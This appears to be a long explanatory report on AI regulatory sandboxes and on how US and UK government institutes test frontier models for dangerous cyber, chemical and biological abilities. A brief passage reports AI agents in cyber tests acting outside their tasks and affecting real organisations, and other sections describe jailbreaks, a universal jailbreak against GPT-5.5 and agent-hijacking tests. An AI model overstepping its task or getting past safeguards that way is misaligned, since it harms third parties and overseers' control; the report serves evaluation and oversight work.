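On 4 December 2026, the Council of the EU announced that EU governments had agreed a broader, non-binding recommendation on sandboxes for any kind of product. Under it, authorities can offer temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*. Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) calls the Commission's September proposal for the recommendation "a quiet attempt at bottom-up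 regulatory simplification". On that reading, countries would learn from their own experiments which rules they can do without. The AI sandboxes are more conservative because firms must still meet the Act's requirements when they launch a product.

### How many EU sandboxes are open

In August 2025, Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, found that Spain had the only working AI sandbox among the 27 EU member states. According to Marcelin, five other states were setting one up, four had announced that they would, and 16 had not communicated any plans (including Spain, these figures add up to 26). The Regulatory Review still counted one in May 2026, when negotiators agreed to the extra year. Others may have opened since then.

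IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025), a survey by an association of privacy professionals, gives a very different impression, stating that many member states had already set up sandboxes. The survey may have counted pilots and other preparatory projects. For example, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has run a simulated sandbox with two medical AI cases, which its *AI regulatory sandboxes* describes as a pilot project.

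Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 and took in 12 high-risk systems. If all 27 EU countries ran a sandbox of that size, there would be 324 places. Most companies with high-risk products would never get a place, so the sandboxes will help them mainly through whatever the authorities publish. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already used its experience with the 12 systems to write guidelines on complying with the Act, which it published in December 2025.

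Staffing is a likely obstacle elsewhere, because an authority needs people who understand both the law and machine learning, and it has to find them while building the rest of its AI supervision. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies building this capacity as a problem, along with coordinating between countries and making the sandboxes attractive enough for companies to join. Because existing methods for assessing AI systems are also fragmented, *The Sandbox Configurator* (2025) proposes a common framework for use inside sandboxes.

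Companies can also test without a sandbox, but they don't get the close guidance or exit report that a sandbox provides. The July amendments widened the rules on trials in real conditions outside sandboxes, including for recruitment, education and credit scoring, according to ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026). ACT, a trade association of app developers, had lobbied for parts of the amendments and welcomed the wider scope for testing. The new provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

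### The EU's testing facilities

Regulators rarely have their own hospital wards or factory lines for testing products, so the EU also funds Testing and Experimentation Facilities. These offer developers test sites and technical staff in four sectors: health care, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities. A company that makes a fruit-picking robot, for instance, could try it in a real orchard.

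The facilities have no power to waive fines or interpret the law. Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes and AI innovation in Europe* likens them to "operational sandboxes" and expects them to support the regulators' sandboxes. The Commission's November rules ask authorities to involve the facilities where appropriate. The authority would supervise the project and explain the law, and the facility would do the practical testing.

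This combination is still being worked out in practice. The Datasphere Initiative, which studies data governance, asks how a product can be tested in several countries and how national test sites can share lessons. The EUSAiR project is writing templates for sandboxes and trying them in pilots. European Digital Innovation Hubs, regional centres that help companies adopt digital technology, can assess whether a product is ready for a sandbox and help its developer define the legal question to test. That could help small firms, which often have a working product but are unsure which rule it might break.

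### Singapore's testing tools and pilot

Singapore started with AI Verify, a set of testing tools that companies could use themselves. It released the tools in May 2022 for an international pilot that attracted more than 50 companies, according to *About artificial intelligence (AI)* from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA later set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop the tools with open-source programmers. The foundation's Project Moonshot is a toolkit for language models that combines benchmarks with red teaming.

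With such tools, the company decides what to test. In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. By May, according to the foundation, it had paired 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testers. The tests covered finished applications, not the underlying models.

The main finding was that risks depend heavily on context, which TechNode Global says includes industry, use, culture, language and organisation. A customer service chatbot that works well in English at a bank could fail in Malay at a clinic, even with the same model. Narrowing the tests to a specific situation proved difficult, so the organisers recommended involving subject experts throughout an application's life.

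*Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy*, published by Singapore's Economic Development Board, reports that people were also needed at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results. This limits how cheap good testing can become, because although software can run thousands of prompts overnight, somebody who knows the clinic has to choose the prompts and recognise a dangerous answer.

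AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Reflections, Insights and Readiness for 2026*, a summary of an industry event, concludes that companies can't copy guardrails (protective filters) from one application to another, because what a filter should block depends on the context.

IMDA used the pilot's lessons in its starter kit, which is voluntary and covers four risks:

- hallucination, where an application presents false statements as fact
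- undesirable content
- disclosure of data that should stay private
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, the kind that red teamers write

A permanent Global AI Assurance Sandbox followed on 7 July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). A company uses the starter kit to decide what to test, and the sandbox then helps it find a tester. Besides the four risks, the organisers suggest checking whether a person can step in when the application goes wrong and whether the application breaks industry-specific rules. By 2026, participants worked in fields including recruitment, health care, education and finance, and AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) invites others to read their published case studies.

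This sandbox is much more like a matching service than an EU sandbox. Its stated aims are to make testing easier, inform future technical standards and support a market for AI testing. In such a market, as in financial auditing, testers would have a conflict of interest because their income would depend on the companies they assess.

### Testing models for US government offices

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, runs a platform called USAi. Agencies can use it to try chatbots, code generation and document summaries in a secure setting. In March 2026, GSA and CAISI (now CAISSI) agreed to improve how the government evaluates models on the platform before agencies adopt them.

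According to GSA, the centre will provide tools and advice on methods, help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks, and support hands-on testing in real federal work. The two agencies will also write guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use for their own purchases. MeriTalk reports instead that the centre itself will select the benchmarks and do the hands-on testing, but GSA's version seems more realistic given the centre's small budget.

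An office that handles disability claims could test several models on real work by having them summarize the same past files, then asking experienced staff to check whether the summaries leave out the detail that decides a claim.

The partnership's stated goal is to help agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". These aims can conflict. If testing shows that a popular model is unreliable for a task, agencies should adopt it later or not at all. The checklists would be more useful if they specified which results should stop a purchase.

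### Dubai and Britain

Dubai's AI Sandbox is for companies whose products are ready or nearly ready to sell. *Dubai Future Foundation launches AI Sandbox* (2026), by the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that applications are open until 18 December 2026. Applicants need at least a minimum viable product (a basic version that customers can already use) and a project that could produce evidence for future rules. Depending on the product, the organisers may seek exemptions from existing rules, which the responsible authorities would have to approve.

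The organisers justify the scheme by citing a figure that 74% of companies have not moved their AI projects beyond experiments. But the figure doesn't measure the effect of regulation. Companies also abandon AI projects because the product doesn't work well enough or the data are poor, and an exemption would not solve either problem.

The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a sandbox called AI Airlock for medical AI. The *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the MHRA is expanding its sandboxes, partly with the National Health Service. The government has also accepted 44 recommendations for regulating AI in health care, including authorisation in stages and closer monitoring after products go on sale. Sandbox trials would fit well with authorisation in stages, because the regulator could allow wider use as evidence accumulates.

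### Have sandboxes improved products or rules?

The best-known evidence comes from finance. The Regulatory Review reports that a study of the British fintech sandbox found that participants raised significantly more capital after entering than comparable companies outside it. Marcelin also cites studies finding that sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and increased fintech investment.

This supports the claim that sandboxes help companies, but it is weak evidence on whether their products became safer. Investors may treat admission to the sandbox as a sign of the regulator's approval, even when it isn't. The regulator also picks the participants and may pick companies that would have done well anyway. Comparing them with similar firms reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because researchers can't see everything the regulator saw in an application.

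For AI, the evidence so far is mostly about guidance. Spain's guidelines and Singapore's starter kit both came out of work with real systems and are available to companies that never took part. Nobody has yet shown that companies that follow them make fewer harmful mistakes. To find out, an authority could give the same hidden test to products from companies that took part and from similar companies that applied but didn't get a place.

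The EU will at least collect more information. National authorities must send the AI Office annual reports on the sandboxes' results, incidents and lessons. The Commission and the member states' AI Board are to evaluate the sandboxes, possibly through an independent body. If the reports mainly count participants and satisfied companies, they will not show whether the sandboxes make anyone safer.

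### Do sandboxes favour large firms or weaken protection?

Entry to a sandbox may be free, but a small company still has to write an application, negotiate a plan and answer the regulator's questions for months. Critics cited in The Regulatory Review argue that large companies can do this more easily because they have lawyers and compliance staff. To help small firms, the EU gives them priority, charges them nothing in most cases and uses the same templates everywhere. These measures remove the fee and some of the paperwork, but a company of five people still has to find someone to do the rest, so help from innovation hubs may matter more than free entry. ACT, whose members include many small developers, is optimistic about the EU-level sandbox, provided that it turns out to be accessible.

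The other main objection is that a sandbox makes a company look respectable while exposing people to an unfinished product. The AI Act partly addresses this. Participants can still face claims for damages, authorities must stop dangerous trials, and leaving a sandbox does not count as approval. But people can't seek compensation for harm they don't know about, and a job applicant may not know that an experimental system rejected them.

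Liability may also keep some companies out of the sandboxes, because they could have to pay for damage. Removing it would attract more companies, but it would move the cost of failed tests to the people in them. That seems a bad trade-off for recruitment or medical software. A public fund or compulsory insurance could cover the damage without leaving injured people to pay.

Differences between countries could weaken protection further. Marcelin warns that providers might choose the least strict sandbox, and countries have some reason to offer one because it could attract AI companies. Mutual recognition makes this more serious, because a lenient authority's exit report could help a product through assessment elsewhere. The common criteria in the November rules are meant to prevent this. Their success will depend partly on how many exit reports become public, which may be limited by authorities'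 duty to protect participants' confidential information. Without the reports, outsiders cannot compare what Spanish and German regulators accepted as adequate testing.

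## How do governments test the most capable models for dangerous abilities?

UK AISI and CAISSI test whether a frontier model could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, and whether the model's safeguards would stop that person. In a sandbox, by contrast, a regulator and a company mostly check whether a product works without harming its users. CAISSI did most of the work described here under its previous name, CAISI.

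### From an agreement to a published result

Neither body can order a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so an evaluation begins with a voluntary agreement. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. The agreements cover tests before and after release, and staff from other agencies can take part, including in classified environments. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes plans to develop shared testing datasets and procedures with CAISI and to study high-risk abilities and safeguards with UK AISI.

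The developer then gives the testers access, often to a version with weaker safeguards. Safeguards include filters around the model (system-level) and refusals it learned in training (model-level). In the capability tests for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the American models ran without the filters but kept their trained refusals. If a model refused part of a task, its score would understate what it could do for someone who had removed those refusals.

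Testers can download a model's weights if the developer has published them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's service. It also reproduced the developer's scores on two public benchmarks, because a faulty installation could have made the model look worse than it was.

Testers next choose a threat and turn it into tasks with checkable results. In cybersecurity, a common type is the capture-the-flag challenge, where a model must exploit a weakness in a test system to find a hidden piece of text. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the text or doesn't.

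Testers then try to find out the most a model can do, which is called capability elicitation. One important setting is the token budget, which limits how much text a model can process during an attempt. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a series of short cyber tasks limited to 2.5 million tokens each. This limit keeps old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can do. In larger simulations, AISI allows 100 million tokens, and models' performance was still improving at that limit. Prompts can also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics questions without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so CAISI used the prompt.

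To interpret models' scores, UK AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its short cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. From a model's success rates, it calculates a time horizon, the length of task, in expert time, that the model would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

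That scale soon became too short. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with the low token limit. Each would take an expert at least eight hours, but UK AISI has timed few people on them, so their real length is uncertain.

After the tests, the evaluators give the developer their findings so that it can fix problems, but the public learns much less. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, CAISI has published five reports on Chinese models since January 2025, a small share of its evaluations.

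Publication can also be slow for political reasons. According to a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. By contrast, CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, seven days after its release in July 2026.

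### Attacks on simulated networks

Capture-the-flag challenges test single skills. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them a year later. A real attack on a company requires many such skills in the right order, often over days.

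UK AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses that an attacker can exploit one after another. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in.

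In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. In May a newer version of Mythos finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement from 3 to 6 could be partly luck. But the newer Mythos also finished "Cooling Tower", a range involving industrial equipment that no model had finished before. A developer can thus make a model considerably more dangerous without changing its name, so a government's assessment may be out of date a month later.

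By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the 32-step attack, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed it once in 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Its single success matters because Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days. Anyone would then be able to download a model that could occasionally complete the attack, about three months after the first model did so.

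UK AISI concludes from these results only that the models can attack small, weakly defended networks once they are inside. The range had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The designers had also made sure that the attack could be completed, which may not be possible on a real network. In April, UK AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and said it would build harder ones.

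UK AISI had expected to use the harder test network for several months, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon defeated it too. UK AISI published the results at the start of December 2026. The model broke into the hardened network on every run, according to *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, on the news page of the British security company fromIT. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that the model needed 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 worth of tokens. Some of its tactics were new to UK AISI's tests.

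UK AISI had tested a pre-release version without the barriers against cyberattacks that OpenAI puts on its public models, so an ordinary customer shouldn't get the same help. The result is more useful as a warning of what attackers may have once someone gets around the barriers or another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months in its 2025 evaluations. It cautioned that open models might not repeat the recent jumps. If they do, organisations have less than a year after such a test result before the ability it measured is widely available.

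In mid-2026, AI agents in cyber tests by UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their tasks, and some of their actions affected real organisations, according to The Indian Express. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and later resumed them, and US agencies issued voluntary guidance on such incidents in October.

### Questions about chemistry and biology

Testers can reset a simulated network and try again, but trying out a model's advice on a chemical weapon would be too dangerous, so governments rely heavily on written questions. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI published in October 2026, is the first benchmark from the company's research agreement with CAISSI. According to FedScoop, Scale asked the government which security risk to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

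DualChem contains realistic questions whose purpose is unclear, such as how to carry out a process that could produce a useful material or a harmful one. Earlier benchmarks mostly contained openly harmful requests. The questions in DualChem cover molecular design, synthesis and the handling of information. Experts selected them, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them.

Scale compared the models' and experts' judgements of how dangerous each question was, and found large differences. It also found that the models did not refuse more often when a question offered little benefit and a high risk, as a cautious chemist would. Training a model to recognise dangerous questions would therefore not be enough, because the models usually answered even the ones they had flagged.

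The accuracy of the best models, about 67%, is a poor measure of uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person already knows, because a model could reach that score with information from any university textbook. To measure uplift, testers would need to give similar tasks to novices with and without the model.

Comparing models with people on the same questions is cheaper and at least shows how a model's score compares with human knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test, while people averaged 22.6%, according to a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, summarised by the Chinese website Huxiu (2026). But written tests leave out laboratory skills, which a novice would also need.

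In CAISI's private biology test, graders record whether a model answers sensitive questions and how much detail it gives, but they do not check whether the answer is right. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and less often than other Chinese ones. A model that confidently gives wrong instructions would do badly on this test, although it might be less dangerous than one that rarely answers but is always correct.

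### Trying to defeat the safeguards

Testers switch safeguards back on when they study them. For this part of the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models with the filters that the public gets, and GLM-5.2 without extra filters, as a company would normally run it on its own servers.

The cyber test has 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose. CAISI sent them directly, then again with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most requests both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It refused none of the 10 tasks that involved building working attack code but stated no malicious purpose.

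A refusal rate thus depends heavily on what the tester asks. The results from the 30 requests alone would make GLM-5.2 look fairly safe. The other result is harder to judge because security staff also write attack code to check whether a fix works, and a model that always refused could not help them.

Safeguards from the best-known developers can fail too. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safety system several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from confirming that the final version worked, so its published finding describes an earlier version.

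Users can remove an open model's refusals, so developers can instead leave dangerous material out of its training data. In October 2026 AISI tested this on open protein models and found it effective, but further training by a user may restore the missing knowledge.

Agent hijacking requires separate tests because it harms the user. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on GLM-5.2 in its replica office, and none succeeded. CAISI's automated search took longer to find a successful attack on GLM-5.2 than on other open models, but less time than on the American closed models.

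### The assessments of Chinese models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. Outside testing is useful because Chinese developers publish few safety results themselves. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them. Only nine releases had results at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

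NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Four shorter assessments followed, including CAISI's assessments of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026).

| Model and date of report | Abilities | Other main results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests (American models: 8%). Its agents were 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions |
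| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Slightly better than DeepSeek V3.1, and behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on software and cyber tasks | Strong censorship in Chinese, little in other languages |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About 8 months behind the best American models | Cheaper than a similar American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Overall similar to a model from six months earlier, and in cyber to one from four months earlier | Weaker safeguards than American models in biology, but better protection against hijacking than other open models |
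| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with UK AISI) | Well behind the leading American models on cyber tasks, the only ones tested | Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks |

To express such gaps in months, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task from the record of successes and failures. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is:

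p = 1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by 10. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points, Claude Opus 4.6 has 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5's 460-point lead gives it odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance, while Opus 4.6 would have about a 76% chance.

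The last step is to find when the best American models reached the Chinese model's level. GPT-5 reached DeepSeek V4 Pro's level about 8 months earlier.

A single ability score hides a lot of variation between subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, so the 8-month gap would matter little to a company that wants a model for mathematics. It did much worse on abstract reasoning (46% against 63%), on CAISI's cyber challenges (32% against 46%) and on CAISI's software test, PortBench (44% against 60%). CAISI gives five subject areas equal weight, and a different weighting would change the gap.

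By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro is level with American models from only two months earlier. CAISI's result differs largely because of the choice of tests. CAISI included two that developers could not have trained on, PortBench and a restricted set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and V4 Pro did poorly on both. Models may have seen the public benchmarks in training, or DeepSeek may have reported the tests that favored its model. But PortBench is secret, like AITE's questions, so outsiders such as DeepSeek cannot check it.

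### Measuring state narratives

The 2025 evaluation also measured how often models repeated the Chinese government's account of events. CAISI asked the models 190 open questions, in English and Chinese, about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

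The rates behind this comparison are fairly low. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. On a larger set of questions, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing these figures with the earlier ones because it changed the questions.

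The published assessments do not support the Just Security article's claim that this alignment is deepening with every new Chinese model, in Mandarin, English and other languages. Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as an older DeepSeek model and less censored in English, and the three assessments from 2026 contain no narrative score.

Language matters, however, because a Spanish-speaking reader may notice nothing unusual about a model that gives Chinese readers the official account of the Tiananmen Square massacre. The article also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write severely insecure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. If that finding is right, a model's political training could affect work unrelated to politics.

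CAISI scores answers only against Chinese narratives because its mandate covers influence from adversaries' systems, so the results can't show whether American models favour the US government's positions.

### Do these assessments serve industrial policy?

The CNAS report *Red Lines* recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. The Chinese journal *Wenhua Zongheng* translated the report, and Huxiu republished the translation with the journal's introduction. According to the introduction, the alleged threats are material for lobbying the US government to suppress China, and American hawks fear that Chinese companies will push American rivals out of the world market.

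The 2025 evaluation was open to criticism on several grounds. Besides testing security, CAISI compared prices and counted downloads, which matter more to competitors than to safety testers. When announcing the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". The report called the Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*.

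CAISI says in its methods that it chose its benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro and did not select them based on results. That would prevent it from picking tests afterwards to make a Chinese model look bad, but it could still have chosen subjects in which it expected American models to be strong.

CAISI's findings are a better defence against the charge that it only wants to promote American products, because some are inconvenient for American companies. In 2025, it reported that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar results, as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) also noted. But seven months later, it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than its American counterpart on most benchmarks. It also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at its release, ahead of any American one.

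The Just Security article argues that joint assessments with allies would be harder for Beijing to dismiss as protectionism. The Kimi K3 assessment is an example of a joint assessment. But the article also calls for the United States to "degrade China's AI developers" and predicts that test results will justify restrictions on their models, so a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the tests are the first step in a trade policy.

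Better measurements may not change the policy much. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points out that evaluations consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, while people in Washington kept saying China was catching up or winning. Nobody she asked there could say how large a lead would be enough.

The criticism is strongest on CAISI's choice of what to publish. CAISI has tested many American models before release, but they appear in the five reports as a standard of comparison. Publishing assessments of those models in the same detail would let readers in other countries judge whether CAISI is equally frank about their weaknesses.

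## Who decides whether government testers get access to a model?

CAISSI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission because anyone could download the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private, so government testers in the United States and Britain get access before release only if the company agrees. The EU is the main exception because the AI Act gives the Commission legal power to evaluate general-purpose models. In 2026 the US government also began to influence whether testers in other countries could get access to American models.

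### What each side gets from a voluntary agreement

The agreements that CAISI announced in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let the government learn what a model can do before its public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also lists improvements to companies' products among the benefits. Companies can learn from state testers because the testers have national security information that companies lack, as an article from the think tank CEPA points out. Before the release of GPT-5, for example, UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all were gone by launch.

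A developer can refuse to share a model, share it only with its safeguards on, or hand it over just a few days before launch. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing period and no penalty for refusing. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can order a company to fix a problem. The government can keep its findings from the public.

### The 30-day window

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that President Trump planned to sign a broad order on AI testing on 21 May 2026 but delayed it because he disliked "certain aspects". His former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called him. An earlier plan gave the government 90 days to review a model, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The order that Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

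The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary procedure:

1. A developer asks whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of hacking abilities.
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
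3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30-day window comes before a model's release to trusted partners, although some news reports place it before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 March, the US government could have it from 30 January. UK AISI would normally wait until 1 March if it counted as a trusted partner. Otherwise, the procedure would give it no access.

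The procedure has drawbacks for developers too. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor notes that the government has no deadline to respond, and that a company can hardly contest a decision that rests on classified evidence.

### The export order against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even inside the United States. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic reportedly could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

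The department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The government had not published the directive when lawyers examined it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026), so the public knew its terms mainly from Anthropic.

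The episode casts doubt on how voluntary the testing is. No public evidence shows that Anthropic had refused a test, but every developer now knows that the government can take a model off the market within a day. Mondaq's analysis had already predicted that the risk of national security scrutiny could make participation nearly mandatory in practice.

### The August framework

At the start of August, a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). On 4 August, officials discussed it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three unnamed people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

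The public knows the outline of the framework from the June order, but not the ability threshold, the testing methods or what happens after a worrying result. The framework gives the government no authority to delay a release, according to CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments might qualify as trusted partners.

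Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The White House could publish the rules on who gets access and when without revealing the test, which has to stay secret for the same reason as AITE's questions.

### Britain's missing model

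Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for a set of US organisations only. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

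On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), an unnamed senior US official defended the request to Politico, saying this had been the policy for every new frontier model, and an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

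That is good evidence for the request, because officials from both governments acknowledged it and the American side gave a reason. It is weaker evidence about Mythos 5.1, which had come out three weeks earlier. Anthropic said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access, which suggests that the government had some influence, but the company did not say who had decided to leave out the British. UK officials had given the Financial Times another explanation, a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

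In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a report in The Telegraph that the White House had reversed its decision. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said publicly that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list the others. The Indian Express reported that, when asked about future access, he told reporters that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

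Politico's report did not name the company that makes Gemini 4 Argon, so the model's inclusion does not show whether the request to OpenAI and Anthropic still stood. The institute's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that it has access to new OpenAI models. Neither announcement mentions a new Anthropic model.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after Politico's report, Trump and six companies signed an accord that relies on private auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their AI can do, internal teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). None of these commitments gives government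 testers access to a model.

The administration did not say at first how it would check compliance. In mid-October a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On 3 December its members met the signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The White House announced afterwards that the companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date.

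OpenAI has given the most detailed description of what its outside assessors will see. In November it announced agreements with four organisations and linked them to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the work, assessors can get source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and can talk to staff.

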